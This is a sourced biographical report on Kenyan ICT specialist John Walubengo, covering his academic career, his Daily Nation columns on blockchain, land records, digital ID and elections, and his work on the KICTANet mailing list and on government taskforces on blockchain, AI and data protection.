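# John Walubengo: Kenyan ICT lecturer, newspaper columnist and Deputy Data Commissioner

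## What did John Walubengo study, and where did he teach?

John Walubengo is a Kenyan specialist in information and communications technology (ICT). He works at the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), which enforces Kenya's law on personal data. Afrobitcoin's *Walubengo John*, a short undated profile, lists him as Deputy Data Commissioner for research, policy and quality assurance. Before that, he taught for many years at what is now Multimedia University of Kenya (MMU), a Nairobi institution that began as a training school for telecoms staff. He also wrote a technology column for the Daily Nation newspaper.

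His earliest dated job began in 2000, when he took charge of a new city-centre branch of the college that became MMU. He ran it until 2005. In 2004 he took a course in internet governance, and from June to August 2007 he was an intern at the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy. These dates come from ICANNWiki, a wiki about the people and organisations around the internet's naming system. By 2008 he was acting principal of the college's School of IT. He later held senior posts in computing services and in the computing faculty, and in 2018 he joined two government taskforces. He was still an MMU lecturer in 2022, and by August 2025 he was at the ODPC.

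His stated specialism is ICT governance, the rules and checks an organisation or country uses to decide who may buy, run and change its computer systems, and who is responsible when they fail. In Kenya, much of this work goes through a Cabinet Secretary, the equivalent of a minister but without a seat in parliament. When a Cabinet Secretary sets up a taskforce, its members' names usually appear in a Gazette notice, an official announcement in the Kenya Gazette, the government's journal of record.

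### Degrees and certificates

Walubengo has a BSc from Kenyatta University in Kenya and an MSc in Strategic Business IT from the University of Portsmouth in England. ICANNWiki lists the BSc as mathematics and computing. Two other biographies list only mathematics, re:publica's *John Walubengo*, for a 2018 conference in Accra, and Connected's *John Walubengo*, for a 2022 Kenyan government conference. The shorter name may just be an abbreviation, but it is unclear how much formal computing he had studied before the master's. None of these biographies gives a year for either degree, and it is unclear whether he studied for the MSc in Portsmouth or from Kenya.

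The conference biographies look like one text that he or his office supplied. Naseba, another event organiser, used nearly the same wording as re:publica and Connected, and all three mistakenly expand CCNA as "Certified Cisco Network Associate" instead of "Cisco Certified Network Associate". Their agreement about his degrees therefore counts as a single source. That is no reason to doubt the degrees, since people seldom invent a BSc in mathematics for a speaker's page, and Walubengo has worked for decades among colleagues who could have checked. But this report has no confirmation from either university.

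The CCNA (Cisco Certified Network Associate) comes from Cisco, which makes network equipment. It tests whether a candidate can set up a small computer network and find faults in it, including giving machines addresses, routing traffic between them and applying basic security. His second certificate, CISA (Certified Information Systems Auditor), comes from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage computer systems. Its holders examine systems that other people run, so they need to know, for example, how to test whether the right people have access to a database, or whether an organisation could recover its records after a failure. The CDPSE (Certified Data Privacy Solutions Engineer), also from ISACA, covers building privacy into a system from the start, which means working out what personal data the system collects, where the data goes and when to delete it.

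In that order, the three certificates mark a move from networks to audit and then to privacy, but only the last can be roughly dated. ICANNWiki already lists both the CCNA and the CISA, so he may have earned them in either order. The CDPSE appears in his 2022 biography but not the 2018 one, so he earned it after his appointment to the Data Protection Taskforce and probably before he joined the regulator. His description of his field also changed, from the design of secure internet systems for local and wide area networks in ICANNWiki to "ICT Governance, Security, Policy & Strategy" by 2018.

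His interest in policy predates that change of label. In 2004, while still running a campus, he took the Internet Governance Capacity Building Programme at DiploFoundation, a non-profit that trains diplomats and officials.

### Strathmore, and a college that kept changing its name

Walubengo's first known teaching post was as founding IT course director at Strathmore University in Nairobi. According to ICANNWiki, he most enjoyed teaching programming, networking and internet technology there. The post is undated, but ICANNWiki places it before his work at the college, and the 2018 biography credits him with more than 20 years in ICT training and consulting. The second half of the 1990s is therefore a reasonable guess.

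Biographers have used MMU's later names for its earlier years, so the rest of his teaching career is hard to follow without some of the institution's history. MMU opened in 1948 as the Central Training School, which trained posts and telecoms staff for East Africa. The school passed to the Kenya Posts and Telecommunications Corporation in 1977, when the East African Community, a regional union of Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania, collapsed. In 1992 it became the Kenya College of Communications Technology (KCCT).

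The university's own accounts disagree about when KCCT became a subsidiary of the phone company Telkom Kenya. Multimedia University of Kenya's *Our History* puts it in 1992, the year of the new name, while its *Brief History of MMU* puts it in 1999 and attributes it to the corporation's break-up. The later date is much more likely, since Telkom Kenya was itself a product of the break-up, which the Kenyan site Paukwa dates to 1998. Paukwa also reports that after the split, KCCT began admitting students who did not work for the postal or phone company, which helps to explain Walubengo's next job.

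The city-centre branch, which specialised in ICT courses, fits that change. When Walubengo took the job in 2000, it had no students, lecturers or facilities. By the time he moved to the main campus, it had some 60 lecturers and about 500 students, or roughly one lecturer for every eight students, so many of the lecturers were presumably part-timers. ICANNWiki also credits him with launching Kenya's first e-learning centre at the branch in 2000. These claims need some caution because the passage is admiring (he built the campus "tirelessly") and seems to draw on a DiploFoundation profile in which he described his own work. The dates and the general picture are plausible, but the claim that the centre was Kenya's first needs a second source, and there isn't one.

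Ownership of the college moved again in 2006, to the Communications Commission of Kenya, then the telecoms regulator. In November 2008 President Mwai Kibaki raised it to a university college under Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology, through Legal Notice No. 155 of 2008. It ran its own affairs but took its academic policies from the parent university. Capital FM's *KCCT gets new status* (2008) reported that KCCT was admitting 2,100 students a year, and that inspectors from the Commission for Higher Education thought it could take another 2,000 in its first year as a university college. MMU became fully independent on 1 March 2013, when it received its charter as a public university.

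Walubengo held at least four posts at the college apart from the city-centre job, and only one of them is dated. The title slide of his conference paper *Alternative Internet Interconnection Model* lists him as acting principal of the School of IT at KCCT. Strathmore's repository, which gives the title as *Alternative internet interconnection models* (2008), links the paper to an ICT conference that year. Capital FM's report lists a School of Information Technology among KCCT's four schools. Although he wrote the slide himself, it is better evidence than a line in a biography ten years later, because he wrote it while he held the job, for an audience that would have included people who knew the college.

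He was also a lecturer and head of IT training, and then acting director of ICT services, the office that runs a university's own networks and computers. An earlier version of the ICANNWiki entry lists both posts with the footnote "User Submitted", so the information probably came from him again. That version uses the name Multimedia University College, which suggests he was acting director sometime between November 2008 and March 2013. He must have been head of training before that, possibly during the KCCT years.

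Walubengo's most senior academic post was a deanship, which sources name differently. The later version of ICANNWiki lists him as dean of the "Information Science and Technology department" and, at the same time, acting director of IT services. The conference biographies list him as founding dean of the Faculty of Computing. These are probably the same deanship. The School of IT that he led in 2008 would have had to be reorganized once the college became part of a university, and whoever was in charge of it then could fairly call himself the founding dean of its successor. The deanship is somewhat better supported than his other academic posts, because ICANNWiki links to the university's own faculty page as well as to his LinkedIn profile. It began after the 2008 conference and had ended by 2018, when re:publica listed it among his past work and introduced him only as a lecturer.

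According to Connected's 2022 biography, he was still a lecturer at MMU. Nation's *John Walubengo*, the newspaper's author page, listed him in the university's Faculty of Computing and IT as late as September 2026, more than a year after he became a Deputy Data Commissioner. The page was probably out of date, though a regulator could in principle keep some teaching. In June 2026, Strathmore University's *Faculty Profiles* also listed a lecturer named John Walubengo in the computing school. He may be the same man, back part-time where he started, but the page gives only a name and rank.

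### The doctorate, and a paper on why African internet was expensive

The 2018 and 2022 biographies both describe Walubengo as a PhD candidate at the University of Nairobi, but neither gives a subject, department or starting date. The 2022 text is weak evidence that he was still working on the degree that year, because it repeats almost all of the 2018 wording, including the phrase "most recently" for taskforces that had finished about three years earlier. Someone did revise the text, adding the CDPSE and a sentence on the taskforces' reports, but did not change the line about the PhD.

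There is no sign that he completed the doctorate. No thesis has been found, and the profile that gives his present office does not call him Dr. The Strathmore page also omits the title for the lecturer who may be the same man, though it gives it to everyone else with the rank of lecturer. He may still be working on a thesis, or may have finished one that has not been catalogued.

His traceable academic work is the 2008 conference paper, which survives as a set of slides. It probably grew out of an earlier paper. According to ICANNWiki, that paper covered affordable access for developing countries and alternative models of interconnection, and he submitted it through DiploFoundation to the IGF's Athens meeting.

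The paper starts with the price of internet capacity, which Walubengo put at $2,500 in Africa for a unit that cost $50 in Europe or America. (The slides give the unit as "1MB", presumably one megabit per second for a month.) He traced the gap to the way networks pay one another. In the telephone system, the company whose customer makes a call pays the company that completes it, according to distance and duration, so a Kenyan operator earns money when someone in London calls Nairobi. Internet networks used the same kind of cables but paid one another differently. Two networks that regard each other as equals in size and reach exchange traffic for free, which is called peering. When one is much bigger, the smaller pays it a monthly fee, called transit. The large American and European networks offered African ones only transit, so Africa paid the full cost of the link as well as the cost of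 delivering its traffic abroad.

He argued that local internet providers had little reason to fight this because they passed the cost on to their customers. Slow liberalisation of the telecoms market made matters worse. The shortage of local content did too, because a Kenyan who reads mostly foreign websites sends nearly every request over the expensive international link.

Walubengo compared three responses. The first was to leave things as they were. The second, which he called the "Half-Way Proposition", would keep peering and transit but have donors pay for large domestic networks, in the hope that northern companies would then find African networks worth peering with. He objected that foreign networks were unlikely to peer in a country without an independent regulator, that donor money needed transparent management, and that the plan did not cover where local content would come from.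 His own "3rd Alternative" added better domestic lines, further liberalisation of international gateways, promotion of local content, stronger regulators and investment in IT education.

The paper has "alternative model" in its title, but it would change surprisingly little about who pays whom. Small networks would still pay big ones, and the proposal is to make African networks big enough to avoid paying. Whether that would work depends on how large a network must be before a northern company agrees to peer, and the slides have no figures or examples of this. Part of the argument doesn't depend on northern companies agreeing, because less Kenyan traffic would cross the expensive link if Kenyans found more of what they want on servers in Kenya. The paper is best read as a policy argument by someone who understood networks well. It contains no data apart from the price comparison, and he did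 not test his third option against the other two.

He made the same case more bluntly on a mailing list of KICTANet, the Kenya ICT Action Network, where officials, businesses, academics and campaigners debate ICT policy. Many Kenyans then expected new undersea cables such as TEAMS and EASSy to solve the price problem. Walubengo told the list that Kenyan providers would still pay transit charges even with these cables, because a cable carries traffic to the big foreign networks, which still set the price of accepting it. He said a network that disliked the price was free to "stay offline". Someone replied, correctly, that many of the largest exchange points were by then in European cities such as London and Amsterdam rather than in the United States. But Walubengo had written "US/Europe", and a Kenyan provider would have paid transit in either.

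## What did he write about in his Daily Nation column?

Walubengo wrote mostly about the computer systems that Kenya's government ran or wanted to run, such as the land registry, the electoral commission's servers and a national digital identity. He worried mainly that whoever controls such a system can cheat with it. For several years his favourite remedy was blockchain, a record that many parties keep together and that is very hard to change.

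No published account seems to explain how the column began or who at the paper recruited him. The earliest trace is an article under his name about how ICT was leaving governments with fewer secrets. It appears among pieces from about 2016 on the page for ICT4Democracy's *Online Civility Will Matter More Than Ever in 2017*, and it probably ran first in the Nation, because it has the same "In Summary" box as the paper's online articles. The earliest column clearly from the Nation dates from shortly before the August 2017 election, and the latest from about 2020. Both dates are inferred from the text because the online copies are undated.

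His 2018 biography for re:publica describes the column as weekly. It ran in a blog section called "dot9", judging by the web address in a notice on a KICTANet mailing list. The Nation's author page still called him a "regular blogger" in September 2026, but the page was probably out of date about his job, so it is poor evidence that the column was still running. KICTANet posted four of his articles on its own site between 7 June and 11 July 2023. The column may have lapsed by then, or he may have been writing for both.

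### Blockchain and AI in 2018

In the Daily Nation column *Why Kenya should care about blockchain and artificial intelligence*, Walubengo explained the purpose of a taskforce that the ICT Cabinet Secretary, Joseph Mucheru, had launched four weeks earlier to publish a plan for Kenya's use of the two technologies. The column mentions a Gazette notice of 9 March 2018, so it probably ran in late March or early April.

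Walubengo described a blockchain as a database that accepts a new entry only when several parties agree to it, and whose entries nobody can reverse. The parties' computers reach agreement through a set of rules called a consensus protocol. He called the alternative a "single point of 'trust' failure". Engineers use "single point of failure" for a part whose breakdown stops the whole machine, and he applied the idea to honesty. If one office keeps the only copy of a record that counts, one corrupt person there can change it, and outsiders may never find out.

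He named finance, lands, customs, insurance, the stock market and elections as sectors that could benefit from blockchain designs, which he thought could also disrupt Uber, Facebook and Google. These sectors differ greatly in what has to be checked. Several organisations could check each change to a share register against the existing list of owners. But customs officers have to find out whether a container holds what the paperwork claims, which cannot be established by linking computers together.

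He defined AI as "any system that acts like humans", meaning one that perceives its surroundings and picks one action from several. His examples were chess computers, self-driving cars and the phone map that directs a driver to the nearest petrol station, though the definition fits the map rather badly. He gave a better definition the following year in the Daily Nation's *Kenya blockchain report a welcome move*, where he wrote that AI means training machines on data so that they can find patterns and use them to predict or act.

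The 2018 column's main example already depended on that second definition. A program could compare a chest X-ray with thousands of earlier ones, he wrote, and find a disease that an expert radiologist would have missed. Rural areas with few radiologists could then get good readings remotely. He cited no trial, but recognising patterns in images was among the things AI did best in 2018. Chatbots that could write an essay or a computer program on request reached the public later, and he didn't foresee them in this column. He also warned that an AI system is only as good as its data and that faulty data could be fatal, which is still true.

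The column's weakest step is its last, where Walubengo wrote that one would "naturally" store the data on a blockchain to be sure they were reliable. If a doctor labels an X-ray showing tuberculosis as healthy, a blockchain can show when the label was entered and that nobody has altered it since, but the label is still wrong, and a program trained on it will learn the mistake. Agreement between computers doesn't help either. They can check whether someone selling land is its registered owner because the record contains the answer, but a record of X-rays doesn't show whether a shadow on a lung is a tumour. Finding out takes another radiologist or another test.

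A blockchain would also leave the AI program itself exposed. Once trained, such a program usually reads a new X-ray using numerical settings it learned from old ones, without looking at the old ones again, so someone could tamper with the settings while the dataset stayed intact. A blockchain can help to reveal changes made to records after their collection. Such changes are a real danger, but a different problem from the faulty data he had just warned about. In *Using Blockchain Technology to Digitise the Land Registry in Kenya*, an article for a Strathmore research centre, Waweru wrote that the country cannot fully benefit unless the data going in is correct.

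Walubengo was a member of the taskforce he was writing about. The note under the column gave only his university post, and he told readers that "the task force" wanted their views, as if he were an outsider. The omission is more serious in the 2019 column, where he welcomed the taskforce's report and urged Kenyans to read it. The Daily Nation's *Inside Kenya's blockchain ecosystem* (2020) dates the report's presentation to July 2019, and he wrote the column the week after its release. The note looks like a stock line, since the same words appear under his other columns, and many people in Kenyan ICT would have known about his role, but an ordinary reader would not have.

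### Land titles

He argued for blockchain most fully, and for longest, in his columns about land. *Lands ministry should go beyond simply digitising records*, from late 2017, was about a plan to move Nairobi's land transactions online from 4 December. Walubengo thought this would make the ministry faster but not more honest. He wrote that older staff had resisted computers, but younger ones welcomed them and planned to keep taking corrupt payments through them. They could switch off the system's safeguards for a chosen sale, then switch them back on.

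*Is digitising the Lands registry enough to curb fraud?*, an undated Daily Nation column, gives a clearer example. Akinyi sells her land to Biketi online. Someone who manages the ministry's server then changes the record to show that she also sold it to Chebet. Both buyers now have a claim, neither knows about the other, and each may seek a loan against the same plot from a different bank. Walubengo proposed that bodies such as the National Lands Commission, the Law Society of Kenya, the banks and the tax authority each check every sale on their own computers. A sale would enter the registry only if a majority approved it.

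About three years after the first land column, he explained in *Why Lands Ministry should consider blockchain solutions* how a land sale would work on a blockchain. In his example, the owner, Mr Onyango, starts the transfer from his phone or computer, and the request goes to every participating organisation. Each organisation's computer checks that the title exists, that he holds it and that the buyer is real. If one organisation tries to push through a false sale, the honest ones ignore it.

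This would make fraud harder, because a cheat would have to corrupt several organisations instead of one clerk. How much harder depends on whether those organisations are independent, and Walubengo's own columns give reasons to doubt that they are. In 2017 he wrote that corrupt cartels across the public and private sectors protect one another. In the later column he listed legal and banking staff among the experts in land fraud, then proposed the Law Society and the Kenya Bankers Association as guardians of the registry. He also used Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after hiding its debts, to show that digital records don't prevent fraud. But by his own account, Enron's auditors, who were supposed to be the outside check, had colluded with the company. His scheme would probably stop a lone official but might not stop the cartels he was most worried about.

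His view did change in one respect. In the later column he pointed out that if nobody can delete or alter an entry, the original "must be of the highest integrity", a condition he had left out of the 2018 AI column. But he didn't explain who would first clean up a registry he described as having missing files, plots with two owners and real titles to plots that did not exist. Putting those records on a blockchain would make the errors harder to remove, yet he concluded that only blockchain could cure the ministry's problems.

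None of the columns discussed here seems to have drawn a published reply. In September 2018, another Daily Nation opinion piece, *Blockchain technology*, asked whether the land registries were ready for the technology, but it did not reply to him by name. The government did not adopt the idea. In 2026, the law firm DLA Piper Africa described Ardhisasa, the state's land platform, as centralised and therefore a "single point of failure".

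### Personal data and digital identity

On 20 March 2018, days after Facebook suspended the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, Walubengo wrote *Why Facebook’s suspension of Cambridge Analytica is instructive for Kenya* in the Daily Nation. Media reports claimed that the company had worked for Kenya's ruling Jubilee Party, which had neither confirmed nor denied it. Walubengo saw nothing wrong with a party hiring data analysts. He considered micro-targeting, or sending voters different messages according to their profiles, ordinary marketing that any serious party ought to do.

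He objected to how Cambridge Analytica got its data. It paid Facebook users $5 to $20 to take a personality test, he wrote, while the software copied the profiles of their friends, who had not consented. He argued that anyone collecting data should ask first, explain the purpose and show that the data are safe, and that Kenya therefore needed a data protection law quickly. Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019) came into force on 25 November 2019, about twenty months after the column.

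His distinction between acceptable targeting and unacceptable collection is less clear than he made it look. By his own account, people took the test expecting a psychological profile of themselves. If a company must explain its purpose, using their answers to target them with political messages would also be wrong, even though they had agreed to take the test. His rule about purpose would therefore restrict much of the micro-targeting he defended.

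He returned to the missing law in *Digital ID project raises storm*, an undated Daily Nation column from after the 2017 election and before the Act. Walubengo supported the government's plan to give each citizen a single digital identity because Kenya could not reliably tell who was grabbing public land, whether old-age payments reached real pensioners or how many voters were "ghosts". He also accepted civil society groups' objections that one body might see everything about a person with no law to restrain it, and that the government had restricted the tender and given the public little say.

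Part of his answer was that encryption could limit the data to authorised staff. This is odd, because he had warned in 2017 that authorised staff were the ones tampering with the land records. His other answer, Estonia's system, was much better. He wrote that separate agencies there keep their own records and citizens decide who may see them. A patient can use a phone to let a doctor open the medical file and nothing else. Government agencies can sometimes look without permission, but the system then alerts the citizen, whereas people can't tell who has looked at a paper file. This design answers the objection because no single office can see everything, but it relies on agencies being unable to turn off the alerts.

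He ended by warning that only openness would keep such projects out of court. In October 2021 the High Court declared the government's Huduma Namba scheme illegal. According to JURIST's *Kenya’s New National Digital ID System Presents Challenges and Opportunities* (2023), the state had not carried out a data protection impact assessment (a study of the risks to people's data), which the 2019 Act required. He was right about the risk of a court case and nearly right about the reason. In a later article for KICTANet, *Kenya’s Digital ID Stalled*, Walubengo still argued that a unique digital ID would increase trust online and make public services more efficient.

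### Election technology

Before the August 2017 election, he gave the electoral commission, the IEBC, a fairly good assessment in *IEBC is readier than it was in 2013, but faces new threats*. In 2013 its server had crashed within two hours as results came in. By 2017 it had stronger servers and a duplicate data centre, and three phone companies would carry results instead of one. The new voter identification kits also counted the people cleared to vote, so a polling station could not send in more votes than it had voters, unless officials had cleared some voters by hand.

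He was more worried about the software that added up the results. In 2013 a bug had made it show an absurd number of spoilt votes, and he feared that malware could now change correct figures on their way to the public screens. Officials could later check the figures against the paper forms, but by then people might have stopped believing the count. Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, could stop the count. He advised the commission to prepare for the worst.

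The Supreme Court annulled the presidential result, despite a margin of about 1.4 million votes. The Carter Center (2017), an American organisation that observes elections, reported that the court cited breaches of the rules on electronic transmission and the commission's failure to give petitioners enough access to its servers. Walubengo had expected disputes over the technology to reach court, but he wrote about attackers and breakdowns and did not consider that the commission might restrict access to its own systems. In another, undated column, he defended storing election results on rented cloud servers, arguing that the commission could reach its data at any hour, though this doesn't settle whether anyone else could check the data.

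He was less generous after the 2022 election. The Supreme Court upheld the result in a case where he was listed as an amicus curiae, someone who assists a court without being a party (Supreme Court of Kenya, 2022). Soon afterwards, he pointed out in an article for KICTANet that many identification kits in Kakamega County had failed and replacements took hours to arrive, so voting there started around midday.

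### ChatGPT

His main article on generative AI, which produces text or images on request, also appeared on KICTANet's site, and there is no sign of a Nation version. He wrote *ChatGPT* around the turn of 2023, when the chatbot was a few weeks old. He called it "the next-generation Google search". Google lists existing pages, while ChatGPT writes a new answer by prediction from a large body of text. He thought it could draft newspaper articles, business plans, sermons and computer code that professionals would hardly need to tidy up.

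He also reported that schools in some places had banned ChatGPT over plagiarism, and that some of its answers were "outright wrong". His own article includes one, because he asked ChatGPT to introduce itself and printed its reply that it was also known as GPT-3, which was an older OpenAI model. In 2018 he had blamed AI's errors on faulty data and suggested a technical fix, but this time he offered no fix and told readers to sign up, ask ChatGPT questions and make up their own minds.

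## How did he take part in making Kenya's ICT policy?

Walubengo argued about ICT policy on KICTANet's mailing list for years before the government asked him to help write it. In 2018 the ICT ministry appointed him to two taskforces, one on blockchain and AI and one on data protection. The data protection taskforce had much more effect, since Kenya passed a data protection law the following year. The taskforces worked as groups and no passage in their output carries his name, so his own influence is easiest to see on the mailing list, where he signed his posts.

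### KICTANet

KICTANet works mainly by email. Someone posts a bill, a news story or a draft, and other members, sometimes including current and former officials, reply. In July 2017 its co-convenor, Grace Githaiga, put the total at more than 35,000 emails, over 25,000 of them on ICT policy. Her figures appear in *Report of the 10th Kenyan IGF* (Okal, Aganyo and Muchiri, 2017), an account of that year's Kenya Internet Governance Forum. The forum is the national version of a UN meeting, and Walubengo had once been an intern at the UN meeting's secretariat.

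Discussion on the list helps prepare the forum. In 2017 members debated a different topic each day for five days, including internet shutdowns, fake news and ICT in the counties, and one member summarised the debate for the meeting in Nairobi. Speakers there included officials from the electoral commission and the president's office, and the organisers planned to take the conclusions to regional and global forums. The forum has no binding power, but campaigners and engineers can question the people who run a system, and officials hear objections early.

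Okal and colleagues thanked Walubengo as one of nine members of KICTANet's steering team. A separate committee under Victor Kapiyo organised the forum, so Walubengo was helping to run the network more than the forum. It is unclear when he joined the steering team or whether he has left it. The report's cover dates the forum to 10 July and its text to 6 July. The text is probably right, because the report charts tweets about the forum collected on the 6th.

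In October 2017 KICTANet sent its members *Blockchain Policy*, a short brief that had grown out of mailing-list discussions and a meeting with companies and officials. KICTANet thanked 22 people for attending the meeting or sending written comments, including Walubengo and the ICT Cabinet Secretary, Joseph Mucheru. *Blockchain Policy* urged people to stop confusing blockchain with Bitcoin, and called for Kenyan uses of the technology, light regulation and a place for it among the government's ICT priorities. It also warned against making false records permanent.

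By January 2018 list members had heard that the government was planning a blockchain taskforce, and one asked how to join. The minister had contributed to the brief, so it may have helped lead to the taskforce. But IBM had announced plans in 2016 to work with the Kenyan government on blockchain for public records, so the ministry could have got the idea without KICTANet.

### An argument about the telecoms regulator

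The fullest example of Walubengo taking part in the list's discussions is from October 2015. His messages survive as quoted text beneath a reply by Otieno (2015), in *Planned amendments bode ill for Communications Authority*. Mwendwa Kivuva had started the thread by posting Walubengo's latest Daily Nation column, so Walubengo was already a columnist before any of the pieces described above appeared.

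The column was about a bill to amend the communications law. As Walubengo read it, the bill would move the power to make rules, such as those on SIM card registration, from the Communications Authority to the Cabinet Secretary, who would only have to consult the Authority. He compared this to the years before 1998, when the state phone company dominated regulation, and quoted the 2010 constitution's provision for an independent regulator. He wrote that if the amendments passed, the government might as well close the Authority.

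John Kariuki, a former head of the secretariat that advises the minister, replied that the changes were less bad than they looked, because such clauses were standard and were already in the 1998 Act. He added that under international trade rules, a regulator counts as independent if it is separate from the phone companies. Walubengo was not convinced. He rather liked the minister at the time, Fred Matiang'i, but worried that a later one might be power-hungry or corrupt. He wanted ministers to set policy, the regulator to make rules under that policy, and companies to follow the rules.

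Kamotho Njenga objected that a regulator with both powers is like a referee who develops the rules as the game goes on. Walubengo agreed that neither side should have too much power, but asked how anyone would measure "consultation". He pointed out that the Ministry of Lands and the National Lands Commission were already fighting over it.

He was right to worry about that word, because a minister can consult the regulator and then ignore the answer. His constitutional argument was weaker, because the article he quoted is about a body that sets media standards, which has little to do with SIM cards. Kariuki's definition of independence helped Walubengo more than either of them noticed. Nyabola (2021) points out in *Old Cracks, New Tech* that the state kept a significant shareholding in the companies that came out of the old phone corporation. A minister in a government that owns part of a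 phone company is not clearly separate from the phone companies either.

In the same thread, Walubengo wanted the current head of the advisory secretariat to explain the bill, but he guessed the wrong name. James Kulubi, another former head, corrected him. Walubengo then searched the list's membership for the right man, Charles Owino Ngesa, and could not find him. He joked that they might have to look for Ngesa at his office, "the analog way". It is unclear whether Ngesa ever answered or whether the argument affected the bill.

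Criticising a minister carried some risk for a lecturer at a public university. Ali Hussein asked, half joking, whether Walubengo still had a job, and he replied that he did, "but not sure for how long". Less than three years later the same ministry, under a different minister, appointed him to both taskforces.

### Three board seats

An earlier version of the ICANNWiki entry lists him as a board member of AfriNIC, ISACA Kenya and KASNEB. AfriNIC allocates internet addresses to organisations in Africa, such as phone companies and universities. ISACA Kenya is the local branch of the association that awards the CISA certificate he holds. KASNEB sets professional examinations in Kenya, chiefly for accountants and company secretaries.

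No record found from AfriNIC, ISACA Kenya or KASNEB confirms that he held any of the three seats, or shows whether "board" meant the governing board or a lesser committee. The entry gives no roles or dates, and its footnote is again "User Submitted". The job title it gives him suggests that he held the seats at some point between 2008 and 2013. The Nation's author page also mentions local and international ICT boards, but it does not name them and probably relies on information from him too.

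In August 2014 the High Court quashed the appointments to the board of the ICT Authority, a state agency. The petitioners had argued, among other things, that two members were ineligible because they lectured at a public university and were therefore public officers. In messages quoted beneath a reply by Kulubi (2014), in *ICT Authority Board Appointments Quashed by the High Court*, Walubengo called it discriminatory to keep so much talent off public boards. As a public-university lecturer, he had a stake in the matter, and Njenga teased him about a seat on the next board.

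When Walubengo saw the judgment, he was delighted to find that the judge had not accepted the argument about lecturers and had quashed the appointments on other grounds. Kulubi was more cautious and warned that each lecturer might still have to prove that his pay did not come from the state.

### The Blockchain and AI Taskforce

Mucheru created the taskforce on 28 February 2018 through Gazette Notice No. 2095, recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya*. The notice, quoted in Baraka FM's *Bitange Ndemo to head digital technologies taskforce at ICT ministry* (2018), also covered 5G and the internet of things, so the taskforce's remit was wider than its name suggests. Bitange Ndemo, a University of Nairobi professor and formerly the ICT ministry's top civil servant, chaired the taskforce.

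Walubengo was a member of the taskforce from the start. Abacus' *Bitange Ndemo to head task force on block chain and artificial intelligence*, a repost of a news report from launch day, lists him among ten members. Citizen Digital's *Govt sets up blockchain taskforce* gives the number as 11, and by the end there were 14. Korir (2019), writing for the ministry, named the others as John Gitau, Lesley Chege, Fred Michuki, Michael Onyango, Elizabeth Ondula, Charity Wayua, Sachin Kamath, Mahmoud Noor, Daniel Obam, Martin Murungi, Stephen Chege and Juliana Rotich. Obam is probably the engineer Walubengo had suggested in 2015 as a possible head of the advisory secretariat.

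Mucheru gave the taskforce three months to recommend what the government should do over the next five years, with further milestones in 2027 and 2032. The taskforce heard presentations over three days in April. Kondo (2018), in *Blockchain taskforce ready with report*, reported in November that the members had finished a 192-page report after receiving about 150 submissions and hearing about 90 presenters. They did not hand it to Mucheru until 25 July 2019, almost 17 months after the launch. The version that Nyabola read had 123 pages, so someone may have cut it or laid it out more tightly.

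The taskforce saw corruption as the main obstacle to Kenya's development and blockchain as a large part of the remedy. Business Daily's *Charting the way forward in Kenya's blockchain adoption* reported 12 recommendations. One was for a national payment gateway, a central point connecting banks, cash machines and mobile-money services. Techweez (2019) reported another, for an official digital currency. The taskforce also wanted "regulatory sandboxes", in which the government would suspend some laws so that companies could test new technology. It backed the Huduma Namba, the national digital identity scheme, as a base for other systems.

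The members had less to say about AI. According to Nyabola, they gave two Kenyan examples: Twiga Foods, which used AI with blockchain to track goods and decide which small traders could get credit, and M-Shule, which adjusted lessons to each pupil. They also suggested that AI could make it faster to sort patients by urgency and help predict droughts, pests and machine failures.

Some of the claims were too strong, such as Ndemo's statement at the handover that using blockchain and AI in general elections would eliminate disputes between political groups. A blockchain could not show whether officials had counted the ballots correctly or turned away eligible voters.

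Nyabola's main criticism was political. She argued that technology is tied to who has power over whom, and that AI could deepen divisions of class and identity in a society as fragmented as Kenya's. She wanted a stronger legal framework first, and the sandbox proposal shows why. In July 2019 the taskforce was asking the government to suspend laws for experimenters, although Kenya had no general data protection law yet.

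It is hard to tell how much of the report came from Walubengo. Before he joined, he had made its central argument, that a record is unsafe when one office controls it, in a 2017 column on land. But KICTANet had made much the same case in its brief, and other members may well have agreed with it already. His own position on digital money is clearer from the Daily Nation column in which he welcomed the report. He supported a currency of digital tokens that the Central Bank would exchange with retail banks, and he described bitcoin as highly volatile. He accepted that "die-hard" bitcoin believers might see a state-controlled cryptocurrency as a contradiction.

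Mucheru promised to publish the report for comment, send it to Parliament and fully support its recommendations. Nyabola found that by May 2021 the government had begun to carry out only one of the recommendations, the single identity database.

Walubengo (2024) complained about the inaction himself in *Government Indifference Hampering Kenya’s Crypto Landscape*, writing that after the report "everything went quiet" in government until 2023, when the Worldcoin project caused an outcry by paying Kenyans in cryptocurrency for scans of their irises. He wrote this just after John Mbadi, the nominee for Treasury Cabinet Secretary, told MPs that he did not know about cryptocurrency and would consult the ICT ministry. The tax authority could tax profits on cryptocurrency, although the Central Bank had warned banks in 2015 not to deal in it. Walubengo wanted the incoming Treasury and ICT ministers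 to state one clear policy. KICTANet then shared his article on the mailing list for debate.

The Treasury published a draft policy on virtual assets four months later, in December 2024. An assessment of money-laundering risks, completed in September 2023, looks like a more direct cause of the draft than the 2018 taskforce. Baker McKenzie's *The evolution of cryptocurrency regulation in Kenya from opposition to legalization* (2025) describes the assessment as a significant shift. It also treats the taskforce as the start of a more open official attitude, which may be true. Kenya unveiled a national AI strategy in March 2025, according to EY's *Kenya releases the National AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), but there is no evidence that the strategy came out of the taskforce's work.

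### The Data Protection Taskforce

Kenya's Ministry of ICT set up its taskforce on privacy and data protection through Gazette Notice No. 4367 of 11 May 2018, according to its *Request for Comments on the Proposed Privacy and Data Protection Policy* (2018). A later notice, No. 7857 of 2018, also covered the appointment, though it is unclear what it changed. A notice in the Kenya Gazette's *Vol. CXXI—No. 27* (2019) extended the taskforce's term by six months from 15 September 2018. Mucheru signed the extension in February 2019, and the Gazette published it on 1 March, about two weeks before the extended term ended.

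The evidence that Walubengo was a member comes from his biographies and from *Data protection Act – lessons from Kenya*, a Daily Nation column he wrote after the Act passed. No official list of the members has turned up, but he is unlikely to have falsely claimed a seat in a national newspaper when 11 other members could have contradicted him.

He wrote the column as advice to other African countries. The taskforce had 12 part-time members, and he said such a group needs people who know policy, law, regulation and the technical side of privacy and security. Law students compared data protection laws from other countries, which helped members find the main principles quickly. Foreign experts helped with disputed clauses. He thought a competent secretariat was essential because part-time members lose track of what they decided at the last meeting.

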